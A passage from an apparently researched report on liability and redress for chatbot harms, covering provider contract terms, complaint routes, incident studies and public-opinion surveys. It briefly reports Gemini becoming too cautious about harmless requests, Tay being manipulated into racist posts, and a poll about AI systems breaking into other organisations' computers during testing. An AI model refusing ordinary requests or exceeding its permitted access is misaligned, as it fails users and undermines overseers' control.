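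A cap also weakens the provider's incentive to be careful. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 users suffered a $10,000 harm. If each victim can recover no more than $240, a provider that skips the $5 precaution expects to pay only 24 cents per user, even if every victim claims and wins. Skipping the precaution would therefore save it money under either negligence or strict liability.

### Paying for other people's claims

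An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually including legal costs. Anthropic requires one from individual users outside Europe for any claim related to their use of Claude, whether or not they broke the rules. Suppose a user asks Claude to summarise a local dispute and posts the result, which falsely accuses a neighbour of theft. If the neighbour sued Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay its legal fees and any damages. The cap would not protect the user because it limits only what Anthropic owes.

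Office Watch's *Six More Warnings Hidden in Copilot's Legal Fine Print* reports that Copilot users must indemnify Microsoft against claims arising from their use of Copilot's output. By contrast, OpenAI asks only businesses and other organisations for an indemnity, so a private ChatGPT user would not have to give one.

### Arbitration and the choice of court

OpenAI's American customers agree to resolve most disputes through arbitration, in which a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The subscriber with the insurance claim must first send OpenAI a notice and allow 60 days for a settlement. After that, either side can start a case with a company called National Arbitration and Mediation. A retired judge or a California lawyer decides it, by video if possible, and the decision is final. Customers can opt out by filling in a form within 30 days of opening their account, usually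 long before any dispute arises.

The contract makes an exception for individual claims in small claims courts. In California, these courts hear claims of up to $12,500 from individuals, so a subscriber could bring the $5,000 claim there without a lawyer, much as Moffatt did in British Columbia. OpenAI could still rely on its liability cap.

Customers also give up the right to join a class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint. This matters most when individual losses are small. If a faulty update cost each of 10,000 users $200, hardly any would hire a lawyer, but together they would have a $2 million claim. OpenAI does batch similar cases when the same lawyers bring 25 or more within 90 days. Up to 50 claimants then share one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. This makes each claim cheaper, but every claimant must still file a separate demand.

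Microsoft likewise requires arbitration and bars class actions for Copilot users in the United States. Anthropic does not require arbitration, but customers outside Europe must sue in San Francisco under California law and waive claims under the laws of other places. A customer in Brazil or India with a $5,000 loss could spend more on going to court in San Francisco than the claim is worth.

### When an agent acts for the user

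OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover its personal agents, called dots, which can act, share content and buy things for a user. Under these terms, users are responsible for what the agents do and for all purchases. They must give clear instructions, set limits and supervise the agent as closely as the task requires. Anthropic also makes users responsible for all of Claude's actions and warns that these may contain errors or not work as the user intended. According to Office Watch, Copilot users bear the same responsibility.

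It is reasonable to make users responsible for decisions they control. A user who gives an agent a bank card can choose a suitable spending limit more easily than the provider can. But OpenAI makes no exception for malfunctions. The user who asked for a €40 kettle and got a €400 coffee machine may have given clear instructions. A €50 limit would have stopped that order, but not an order for the wrong €40 kettle. Checking every purchase beforehand would prevent both mistakes, but then the agent would save the user little work.

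OpenAI tells users to report any error with a purchase promptly to their bank or payment company, which may treat the payment as authorised and refuse a refund. The user could then go back to OpenAI, but its contract makes the user responsible for the purchase.

These clauses do not clearly rule out a claim against the provider. Being "responsible" for a purchase may only mean that the user has to pay the shop. OpenAI could still owe the user compensation for a badly designed agent, subject to the disclaimers and the liability cap. A court's reading of "responsible" could therefore matter most in Europe, where OpenAI's consumer terms contain no cap.

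### The companies' case for these clauses

Anthropic tells its customers in capital letters that the limits on its liability are essential and that it would not offer the service under these terms without them. The economic argument for leaving losses with users is that they know the stakes and can check the answer, while a company that charges $20 a month, or nothing, cannot tell whether a wrong date will cost a user nothing or a $5 million contract. A cap also makes the company's costs from a faulty update more predictable.

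The warnings are useful because chatbots make mistakes, and people should not rely on a single answer for a medical or legal decision. Pandit and colleagues argue that either the services are poor or the companies are using disclaimers to avoid their legal duties. A third possibility is that a chatbot is right often enough to be worth its price, but its developer can't guarantee any particular answer.

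This justifies some limit, but not necessarily one as low as $100. In the earlier example, compensating every victim in full would cost a provider $10 per user. If that covered a year, it would be about 4% of a $240 annual subscription. The real figure could be much higher or lower, and the companies do not publish the data needed to estimate it. Providers of free services would find the cost harder to recover.

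Companies also accept more liability to some customers than to others. OpenAI promises to indemnify businesses that use its models or ChatGPT Enterprise if somebody claims an output infringes intellectual property rights. The promise has exceptions, for instance if the customer ignored safety features or should have known the output was infringing. It does not cover bad advice, but it shows that a developer can bear some of the risk of its outputs when customers have enough bargaining power. Consumers have little bargaining power, and they can't easily find better terms elsewhere because the main services offer similar ones.

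### When a clause does not bind

A clause in the contract may have no legal effect. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability only as far as the law permits. In California, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for fraud, deliberately injuring someone or breaking the law. Judges there can also refuse to enforce a clause that is unconscionable, meaning roughly that the stronger party imposed it and it is unreasonably one-sided. Consumers often raise this objection to arbitration clauses, with mixed success.

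The EU protects consumers more. Its 1993 directive on unfair contract terms covers clauses that the consumer had no chance to negotiate. Such a clause does not bind the consumer if, "contrary to the requirement of good faith", it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The rest of the contract normally stays in force. The EU's Court of Justice has suggested asking whether a company that deals fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the clause in an individual negotiation. A well-informed customer seems unlikely to accept a $100 limit on compensation for a serious loss without a discount, though a user of a free service might.

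Pandit and colleagues think many of the clauses they read could fail this test. Good faith requires companies to deal openly and not to exploit a consumer's weaker position, but five of the six companies spread their terms over several documents and mix in clauses meant for businesses. The researchers see an imbalance in making users liable for a system the company controls. They also compare the contracts with the directive's list of suspect clauses, which includes clauses that limit a consumer's rights when a service performs badly, let a company change the service without a valid reason, or let only the company decide whether the service meets the contract.

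The list is only a guide, so a clause on it is not automatically unfair. A court would consider each clause in context, and Pandit and colleagues mostly write "potentially unfair". They are firmer about DeepSeek, whose terms applied only Chinese law and required customers to bring disputes in China. EU rules generally let consumers sue a foreign company in their own country if it targets customers there, and a contract cannot take away the basic protections of their own law. A customer might therefore win against DeepSeek in Ireland but could find it hard to collect the money in China.

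The companies already offer Europeans different contracts. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises consumers "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for reasonably foreseeable losses and lets them sue in their local courts under local law. The cap and the indemnity apply only to business use. The cap could therefore limit a freelance translator's claim for €5,000 lost on a client's job, but not a private user's claim for the same loss. The private user could cite OpenAI's warning about inaccurate answers as evidence that the loss was foreseeable, although OpenAI could cite it to argue that the user should have checked. The audit had no question about promises of reasonable skill and care, because it looked for measurable standards such as 99% uptime.

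Anthropic still caps its liability to EU consumers at €100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater. The cap does not apply to death or injury caused by the company's negligence, to fraud, or to rights it cannot legally limit. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) has the same exceptions and confirms that paying subscribers are entitled to a service of satisfactory quality that is fit for purpose. In Europe, the cap therefore matters mostly for financial losses like the missed insurance payout.

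An unenforceable clause can still save a company money if customers believe it. Anthropic tells users outside Europe that "some or all" of its limits may not apply to them, but doesn't explain which limits or where. Pandit and colleagues note that consumers rarely have a lawyer who could tell them. Someone who reads that Anthropic will pay no more than $100 may reasonably decide that a $5,000 claim is pointless, even where a court would ignore the limit.

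### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract generally binds only those who accept it. Suzanne Adams's estate says she never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI probably can't apply its liability cap or arbitration clause to her. The same is true of someone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime while talking to a stranger. The eight states suing OpenAI have not given up their own enforcement powers by contract. A customer who uses a shop's chatbot may have accepted the shop's terms but not those of the company that built the model.

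It is less clear whether the terms bind children. OpenAI lets people use ChatGPT from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, but minors in most American states can cancel many of the contracts they make. When a user dies, relatives may also have a claim for their own loss, and courts disagree on how far the user's agreement to arbitrate binds the relatives.

An indemnity can make the user pay for harm to bystanders. If Anthropic had to compensate someone injured through a customer's use of Claude, it could demand the money from that customer. Most individuals could not pay a large award, so Anthropic would probably still pay most of it.

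## What happens after a harm is reported

Someone who loses money because of a chatbot will probably complain to the company long before going to court. Companies publish little about the complaints they receive, so most of the evidence comes from their instructions to users, interviews with people who complained, and press reports.

### One complaint to OpenAI

Suppose the American subscriber who lost a $5,000 insurance payout, because ChatGPT gave the wrong deadline, wants OpenAI to put it right.

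| Step | What the subscriber is told | What the step can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Report in the app | How to submit it, with no mention of a reply | Possibly better answers for other users |
| Web form | To expect a confirmation | Removal or restriction of content |
| Support | How to reach it | Help with an account, or an answer to a question |
| Dispute notice | That arbitration may follow after 60 days | A settlement |
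| Regulator | Depends on the regulator | An investigation, and occasionally a refund |
| Arbitration or small claims court | The decision and usually the reasons | An order to pay |

The quickest step is to tap the thumbs-down icon under the answer and choose "Safety or Legal concern". OpenAI offers that option for content that may break its terms or the law, and a wrong date probably does neither. If the date came from an unreliable website, OpenAI may stop ChatGPT from relying on that site, which would help other users but not the subscriber.

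OpenAI's web form, *Report Content*, seems designed for material that someone else posted. OpenAI promises to notify "the content owner" if it acts on a report, but under its own terms, the user who asked for a ChatGPT answer owns it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested this form in September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful material about suicide and eating disorders, and reported 20 of the answers separately. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* says that they received one reply within two weeks. The reply did not identify which report it answered or offer a next step. The test was small, and OpenAI may have treated 20 reports from one account as a single complaint. The test also can't show whether OpenAI changed anything because of the reports.

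OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the official contact point for users in the EU, although there is also a phone number. A person harmed by a chatbot may therefore have to explain the problem to another chatbot first. In the UK, OpenAI aims to review complaints under the Online Safety Act within 10 business days, but its page *The UK Online Safety Act* tells users to expect a follow-up only if the company needs more information or has some to share. The act itself mainly concerns illegal content and content harmful to children, so it would not help with an insurance deadline.

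The dispute notice is the first step designed to settle a claim. The subscriber describes the dispute and the product involved on OpenAI's *Informal Dispute Resolutions* form. Under OpenAI's terms, either side can then ask for a settlement conference, and the legal time limit for suing is paused during the talks. If the talks fail, the arbitrator does not learn what either side offered until after deciding the case, so the subscriber can negotiate without weakening the claim. These rules are fairly generous, but a user who only clicks the thumbs-down icon may never find them.

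A regulator is more useful when many people have the same complaint. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) explains that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over deceptive practices and share refunds among the victims. The FTC does not settle individual complaints, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to obtain refunds. The subscriber's report would at most add to the evidence for a wider case.

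Europeans have some cheaper options. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, says in *How can I dispute a platform decision?* that people who disagree with an online platform's decision can go to an independent dispute body for little or nothing and still sue later. The scheme mainly suits disputes over posts and accounts, and may not cover a private conversation with ChatGPT.

In September 2026, OpenAI's European terms also still sent consumers to an EU website for online disputes. That website had closed on 20 July 2025, according to ECC-Net Malta's *The Online dispute resolution (ODR) platform is now closed*, though national dispute bodies remain available. The dead link stayed in the terms for more than a year, which suggests that few people use this route or that nobody at the company was checking it.

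### Complaints about AI companions

Some users have described what happened when they complained. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults in November 2025, all recruited from Reddit communities. The participants had used AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, for four months to five years. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika and Nomi.AI, while others had formed a relationship with ChatGPT or another general chatbot.

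One participant used a Nomi companion to work through emotions, but it kept bringing up a sexual fetish. Contacting support and trying tricks from Reddit did not help, and the participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another had nightmares after companions introduced sexual violence into a conversation without warning. Several were distressed when their companion's personality changed because a company had replaced the model behind it.

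Safety measures upset people too. One ChatGPT user felt stigmatised when they expressed a feeling and the system responded by changing its tone and displaying a badge. The user filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and said the company had ignored it for more than a month.

Only a few participants described complaining to a company, but their accounts were similar. One described online forums where a lead developer told people they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and the company deleted negative posts and blocked users who asked questions. A Replika moderator suggested that another participant had probably tried to get round the app's safety rules.

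Participants mostly wanted the companies to act, rather than a ban on companions or no regulation. Several supported age limits, but one objected to handing over identity details and another, who worked with teenagers, expected teenagers to get round any check. One participant accepted intervention over suicide but opposed safeguards that would remove a companion's personality. Eom and colleagues suggest that companies could give notice of major model changes, let users appeal against disruptive safety measures and respond properly to reports of harm. These would be easier to provide than a single safety setting that suits everybody, because some participants wanted protection from unexpected content and others wanted fewer interruptions.

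The study does not show how often companies dismiss complaints. Much of the detail comes from one participant, and Eom and colleagues did not set out to verify the accounts or get the companies' side. People who left after a serious harm are also less likely to be in a Reddit community for enthusiasts, so the worst experiences may be missing.

### What companies say in public

The AI Incident Database covers many more companies. It collects reports, mostly from the news, of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Its founders were inspired by aviation databases, which help airlines avoid repeating each other's accidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports in the database on 10 March 2025. It classified each incident by whether the developer and deployer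 were known and whether they were the same organisation. Two of the researchers also coded who had been harmed, and found users among the victims in 35% of incidents.

Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response, meaning a public statement in which a developer or deployer acknowledges the incident. Richards and colleagues examined the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found that only five met this definition (though one passage of their paper gives the total as 64). The others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained from companies. Many of the companies' comments shifted the blame. For example, after a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer said that customers could adapt the tool to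 their own practice.

Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable responsible company was not associated with better accountability. The same organisation had built and deployed the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with a response. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. In one case, fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school led parents to organise, the police to investigate and lawmakers to propose new offences.

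This comparison is weak evidence. If nobody knows who is responsible for an incident, the tagged responses must have come from other people. Excluding incidents where nobody knows who is responsible, one organisation had both built and deployed the AI in about 47% of incidents with a response and about 50% of all incidents, so the rates barely differ. The five genuine responses are better evidence for the conclusion. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of incidents, yet almost none of these developers and deployers had publicly accounted for what happened, at least in the reports the editors had tagged.

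A database built from press reports can show how companies, victims and politicians react in public, but not how common a harm is. Journalists prefer surprising stories, so a wrong insurance deadline would hardly make the news. Nearly all the reports are in English, and a few editors submitted hundreds of them. The database also cannot show how many users privately received a refund or other redress. The incident reports that California and New York require from developers would not fill this gap, since they go to officials and mainly cover catastrophic risks.

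### Two explanations compared

Two of the rare official responses concerned chatbots. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised in a blog post. He blamed a coordinated attack by users but admitted that Microsoft had overlooked the weakness they exploited. He also described the earlier tests and called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users. Richards and colleagues object that Lee presented a very large public experiment as the obvious next step.

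In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. In its first statement, on X, Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and promised a fix, but defended the general aim of showing a wide range of people. Richards and colleagues point out that the statement contained no real apology. They do not discuss the longer blog post Google published two days later. There Google apologised and explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for requests where this made no sense, and that the model had also become too cautious about harmless requests.

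Google's second explanation was more specific than Microsoft's about the technical cause, but Microsoft was franker about failing to anticipate misuse. Microsoft took Tay offline and Google paused Gemini's images of people, but neither company offered compensation or a way for those affected to seek it. Few people could have shown a financial loss in either case. The offensive output was public, so denying it would have been pointless. A company has more reason to stay silent when a user has been injured, because the user could quote its explanation in court.

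Microsoft did more when a different incident harmed an organisation, opening an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues see this as tentative evidence that organisations get better responses than individual users, but two incidents are too few to establish that.

### What people demand and how organisations resist

Many disputes go beyond a complaint and a public statement. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of an organisation responsible for an AI system. They chose these from 87 candidates in the AI Incident Database, earlier studies and the news, keeping those with an identifiable target and a concrete demand. Using Bovens's definition of accountability, they treated the people making demands as the forum, the party to which an organisation must answer, and asked whether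 the organisation did so.

Victims typically begin by seeking a remedy for their own loss. Their demands often widen to the system's design, the organisation's use of it or the lack of human oversight. Campaign groups and unions may join in, sometimes before anyone has been hurt. Pi and colleagues identify six ways in which organisations resist:

| Form of resistance | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Workday said it only supplied software for screening job applicants and did not make hiring decisions. A court rejected the argument. |
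| Denying or playing down the harm | An executive at a US eating disorder charity accused a user of lying about its chatbot, then retracted this. |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, said an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it. |
| Defending the AI | After a false face match led to an arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work. |
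| Withholding information | Idaho called its formula for setting care budgets a trade secret. |
| Conceding partially or slowly | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted changing the algorithm that had cut their care. |

Some of these responses are legitimate. A police officer may have misused a sound tool, and Pi and colleagues accept that blaming a human operator is sometimes valid. A company is also entitled to argue that a law does not apply to it. But even an argument that eventually fails can protect an organisation, because the victim has to spend time and money answering it.

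The disputes that ended quickly had an obvious harm, a clear link to a particular decision and an alternative that was easy to adopt. In 2020, for instance, British students protested against grades set by an algorithm, and the government replaced those grades with teachers' assessments the same year. The Idaho dispute has lasted 14 years. The claimants could not examine the formula, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts. They won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but Idaho still had not fully introduced the new one by 2026.

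A complaint can also change a service without compensating anyone. Character.AI restricted minors' access to its chats while the families' lawsuits were unresolved. Because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, their cases cannot show how often ordinary complaints succeed. The subscriber with the missed deadline can identify the company and the loss, but a single private claim puts little pressure on OpenAI.

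### Proposals for better redress

The Ada Lovelace Institute has recommended that the UK have an AI ombudsman, an independent official who would settle disputes outside court. The ombudsman could also direct people to the right regulator and tell the government which harms recur. Governments could train existing ombudsmen in AI or create a specialist one, as Pi and Proctor suggest. They argue that an ombudsman is faster and cheaper than a court, but do not estimate the cost.

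If a complaints scheme spent $500 on each case and the average loss was $200, deciding 10,000 complaints a year would cost $5 million, more than the $2 million in dispute. The scheme could still be worthwhile if it led providers to fix recurring faults. Charging providers for each case would encourage them to settle complaints early, but might also lead them to pay weak claims because fighting them costs more.

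An ombudsman would also need power over companies. Traders responded positively to only 2% of complaints on the EU's now-closed dispute website, or about 200 a year, according to Bird & Bird's *The End of the European Online Dispute Resolution Platform*. By contrast, Finland's data protection ombudsman could order the police to inform people after officers had used Clearview AI without proper safeguards. The EU has since updated its rules on settling consumer disputes outside court, and online businesses face new obligations, according to Werneck's *New Rules on Dispute Resolution for E-Commerce*.

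Collective claims would help when many people suffer small losses. An EU directive of 2020 lets approved bodies, such as consumer organisations, seek compensation for a whole group, including for breaches of the AI Act. In the example of the faulty update, 10,000 users each lost $200. If they were awarded the full $2 million and the $600,000 cost of the case came out of it, each would receive $140. But the consumer organisation would have to raise the $600,000 in advance and could lose it. Collective mediation or arbitration may be cheaper, though it generally helps only those who know about it and sign up.

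Better access to logs would make individual and collective claims easier to prove. A user can normally save a conversation, but can't see which hidden instructions the provider added or whether its safety system raised an alarm. The disclosure rules in the EU's product liability directive would not help with a purely financial loss like the missed payout.

Keeping more records takes more storage and puts users' privacy at greater risk. Conversations with an AI companion can be extremely intimate, and the longer a provider keeps them, the more there is for hackers to steal or lawyers to demand. Providers could reduce the risk by keeping the model version and safety alerts for longer than the conversation, and letting users choose whether to save the conversation. Even a complete log would not prove that the subscriber would have met the insurance deadline if ChatGPT had given the right date.

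## Surveys of whom people hold responsible and what redress they expect

Court records and incident databases miss most people who lose a modest sum because of a chatbot. Surveys can reach some of them, and can also show who the wider public thinks should be responsible for such losses. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications, commissioned one of the most detailed. A research firm questioned 4,000 adults online in January 2025.

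Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) presents the survey results. The firm set quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, work and social class so that the sample resembled the adult population. But all respondents belonged to an online panel, so the survey leaves out people without internet access, who tend to have lower incomes and less education.

### Who should prevent harm

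The survey asked how much responsibility three parties should take for ensuring that generative AI outputs do not lead to loss or harm. It defined the developer as whoever develops the code or model, and the "host" as whoever makes the tool available to the user. A host can be a provider such as OpenAI or a deployer such as Air Canada, so the answers do not distinguish between the two.

| Party | Fully responsible | Mostly | Partly | Not at all | Don't know |
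|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 48% | 29% | 14% | 2% | 7% |
| Host | 42% | 31% | 18% | 2% | 7% |
| User | 19% | 26% | 37% | 9% | 8% |

Respondents rated each party separately, so these figures are not shares of blame. The "fully responsible" column adds up to 109% because some people held more than one party fully responsible. Overall, 77% thought developers should be mostly or fully responsible and 73% thought the same of hosts, so at least half of the respondents thought this about both.

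The question also defined responsibility as checking outputs and making sure they don't harm people, which is a duty to prevent harm rather than to pay for it. A respondent could think that a developer should test its model thoroughly and still think that a user who ignored a clear warning should bear the loss.

Among people who had used generative AI, 51% thought users should be mostly or fully responsible, compared with 42% of those who had not used it. Thinks Insight & Strategy also sorted respondents into five groups by attitude. In the most hostile group, 71% held developers fully responsible, compared with 21% of a group that uses AI often but distrusts it. The firm used the answers to this question to form the groups, which makes the contrast less informative.

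### Whom people think the law holds to account

The survey then described six situations and asked whom UK regulators and law currently hold accountable. Respondents could choose several parties, say that nobody was accountable, or say that they didn't know.

| Situation | Host | Developer | Users | Nobody | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss from misleading or incorrect advice | 26% | 29% | 24% | 16% | 27% |
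| Financial loss because the user misinterpreted the output | 19% | 22% | 36% | 16% | 25% |
| Disinformation through deepfakes | 30% | 32% | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| False or misleading news articles written by AI | 31% | 32% | 20% | 17% | 24% |
| Training on personal data beyond what the law allows | 29% | 37% | 19% | 14% | 26% |
| Poor health after following misleading or incorrect advice | 25% | 27% | 27% | 18% | 27% |

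At most 37% of respondents held any one party accountable, in the case of developers that illegally train a model on personal data. The UK has a regulator that can fine companies for this, yet 14% thought nobody was accountable and 26% did not know. In every situation, between 40% and 45% of respondents gave one of those two answers.

People therefore seem to expect more of developers than they think the law demands, but comparing the 77% with the 37% exaggerates the gap, because someone who knows nothing about the law can still have an opinion about who ought to prevent harm. When respondents were asked more directly to place themselves between two opposing statements, 65% leaned towards the view that there is not enough regulation to hold hosts and developers to account, and 11% leaned the other way.

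Respondents assigned responsibility differently in the two financial situations. When the loss came from the user's misinterpretation, the share who named users rose from 24% to 36%, and the share who named developers fell from 29% to 22%. A court that divides fault between the parties would also treat these cases differently.

It is less clear what respondents meant when they said that users are held accountable. The survey defined being held accountable as facing fines, legal action or demands for compensation. A person who loses their savings after taking bad advice faces none of these, but many respondents probably counted such a loss as being held accountable.

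Many people also didn't know which authority to turn to. When the survey listed possible regulators of generative AI, 32% said there was no regulation, and only 24% picked any of the four bodies behind the survey. The most commonly chosen body, at 25%, was the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives security advice and does not handle consumer complaints about chatbots.

### Who has tried to get redress

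Only 22% of respondents were confident that people can seek compensation if something goes wrong with generative AI, while 44% were not. The rest had no view either way or did not know. Confidence was higher among people who had used generative AI (33%) than among those who had not (10%).

The survey also asked users whether they had ever sought redress, such as compensation, an apology or a change to the tool. Only 6% had. Another 12% had needed redress but did not know how to get it, and 10% had needed it but did not think it was possible. All three figures are probably shares of the 2,037 users, although Thinks Insight & Strategy describes the last two as shares of the people who had not sought redress, and a footnote says that all 4,000 respondents answered. The questionnaire put the question only to users, and the 589 people who had sought or needed redress make up 29% of them, which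 is close to the sum of the three figures.

If so, about 28 in 100 users wanted redress, and only 6 of those 28, or roughly one in five, tried to get it. In the earlier example of a $5 precaution, a provider did better by skipping it when one victim in five claimed. The survey's figure doesn't directly measure that claim rate, because it includes people who only wanted an apology or a better tool. It also doesn't show how many of those who tried got anything.

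Most of these problems were probably minor. About 70% of users had experienced a problem with an AI's output, and 11% of those said it had harmed them or somebody else. That is about 8% of all users, far fewer than the 28% who had wanted redress. When the 589 people described their problems, 16% reported false or incorrect information, the most common complaint, and 2% said they had been victims of a scam. These figures are therefore not evidence that more than a fifth of users have lost money and gone without compensation.

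The survey also did not ask some people with a reason to complain about redress. It found that 40% of respondents had used generative AI without realising it, often by reading a summary in their search results, but it did not put the redress question to those who had only read such summaries. It also did not put the question to people who had never used AI but had suffered from somebody else's use of it, such as a person whom a chatbot had falsely accused of a crime.

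### What compensation people expect

About 1,330 respondents considered a person who uses an AI tool to calculate the tax on a pension withdrawal. The figure is wrong, so the person pays HMRC (the UK's tax authority) the wrong amount and incurs a penalty. A separate group of about the same size considered a person who loses money on an investment that an AI tool recommended. Both groups said what they would expect to happen next and could choose more than one form of redress.

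| Expected outcome | Wrong tax calculation | Bad investment recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The person could not seek any compensation | 41% | 53% |
| The person could seek compensation from the developer | 20% | 20% |
| The person could seek compensation from the host | 18% | 18% |
| HMRC would let the person correct the error without a penalty | 27% | Not an option |
| The person could seek compensation from HMRC | 17% | Not an option |
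| The person could seek compensation from the company they invested in | Not an option | 16% |
| The person could seek compensation from their trading platform | Not an option | 15% |

Thinks Insight & Strategy suggests that people were more pessimistic about the investment because they see investing as inherently risky. It is also harder to show that the AI was at fault for an investment loss than for a wrong tax calculation, because even a sensible investment can lose money.

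People who had used AI were less likely than non-users to rule out compensation for the tax error (37% against 45%) but more likely to rule it out for the investment (59% against 46%). Perhaps users know more about the risks of asking a chatbot for investment tips, but the survey did not collect their reasons.

Respondents who expect no compensation may still think some is owed. They might think the developer ought to pay but that the law does not require it to, or that the taxpayer has a good legal claim but the company would refuse and a lawyer would cost more than the penalty. Others might have chosen the same answer because they believe the taxpayer should have checked the figure and deserves nothing. The question had no "don't know" option, so respondents with no idea also had to pick an answer and could have picked this one.

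The survey can't show how the 41% divide among these views. Some of them may well have blamed the taxpayer, since 45% of all respondents thought users should be mostly or fully responsible for preventing harm. But only 2% thought developers had no responsibility.

People's expectations are also a poor guide to the law. According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, existing contract and tort law will govern most AI harms. The taxpayer might therefore be owed money if they could prove that the company broke its contract or was careless. In practice, they would have to identify the right company, overcome its disclaimers and decide whether the penalty was large enough to justify a claim. A respondent who expected no compensation could therefore be right about the outcome even if the taxpayer had a valid claim. The 27% who expected HMRC to waive the penalty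 because AI had caused the error may have been too optimistic. HMRC does not normally charge a penalty if the taxpayer took reasonable care, but relying on a chatbot is not enough to prove that.

A survey could ask separately whether the company should pay, whether the law requires it to, and whether the victim would actually get the money.

### When a business uses a chatbot

In March 2024, a month after the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 people in 17 countries and territories about businesses whose chatbots give customers incorrect information. 71% thought the business should generally be held responsible. When asked who was most responsible, 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% chose its developer, 3% chose the customer, and 3% said nobody.

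The DRCF survey put developers slightly ahead of hosts, but this does not necessarily conflict with YouGov's result. YouGov asked about a company whose chatbot gives out information on its behalf. Respondents could easily imagine an airline or a bank, while the developer would be a business they had never heard of. The DRCF survey asked about generative AI in general, where the best-known host, OpenAI, is also the developer. YouGov also made people choose one party, and asked about blame for an error instead of the duty to prevent one. Even so, Thinks Insight & Strategy acknowledges that its result differs from what its own 2024 interviews suggested.

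Across all the markets YouGov surveyed, 79% of respondents held companies responsible for errors on their websites and 76% for errors by customer service staff. People are therefore only slightly less likely to hold companies responsible for a chatbot's errors, and most would probably agree with the tribunal's decision against Air Canada.

The answers varied widely between countries. In Great Britain, 81% held companies responsible for their chatbots' errors, compared with 64% in Germany, 63% in India and 57% in France. Britain also had the highest figure for errors on websites, at 88%, and France had the lowest, at 67%. That 21-point gap is nearly as large as the 24-point gap on chatbots, so most of the difference between the two countries has little to do with AI. Differences in translation may also play a part.

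### Polls on suing AI companies and making them liable

More recent polls have asked about lawsuits and legal liability, often in connection with children or suicide. In 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, and YouGov polled 2,000 adults of voting age. *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* reports that 90% thought families should be able to sue an AI company whose products had played a part in a child's suicide, sexual exploitation, psychosis or addiction, including 88% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters.

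DOAR (2026), a consultancy that helps lawyers prepare for trials, surveyed 1,010 jury-eligible Americans. Two-thirds said that companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. This is well below the 90% support for a right to sue, but the two results are compatible, because a right to sue only gives a family the chance to prove its case, and a juror could support that right and still decide for the company. DOAR's question was also not limited to children.

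Older people were more likely to hold the company responsible in DOAR's survey, and people familiar with AI were less likely to. Younger people also tend to use AI more, so the difference by familiarity may only reflect age. If familiarity itself matters, juries might become more lenient as more people use chatbots. But general opinions are a weak guide to verdicts, because jurors hear evidence about a particular person and have to follow the judge's instructions.

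*Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 1,454 people in Canada. Asked who was primarily responsible when chatbots harm young people, 56% chose AI companies, 12% parents, 9% the young people themselves and 8% the government. The centre calls this an "unambiguous democratic mandate" for imposing legal duties on companies, which overstates the result because people can blame a company without agreeing on what the law should make it do. The 69% who wanted stricter rules on how chatbots interact with young people are better evidence of what the public wants from the law.

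British opinion is similar even when no consumer is involved. In 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI, followed by the individual researchers or engineers at 14%. The organisation whose computers were broken into was chosen by 7%. In the same survey, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes, while 24% favoured industry self-regulation.

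Support for liability is not new. Three months before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), published by the technology think tank ITIF, reported that 70% of British adults favoured holding AI companies legally accountable for negative outcomes. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* put the figure at 73% of voters. The British figure in 2026 is lower, but the polls asked different questions, so the difference does not mean that support has fallen.

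### How the wording changes the answers

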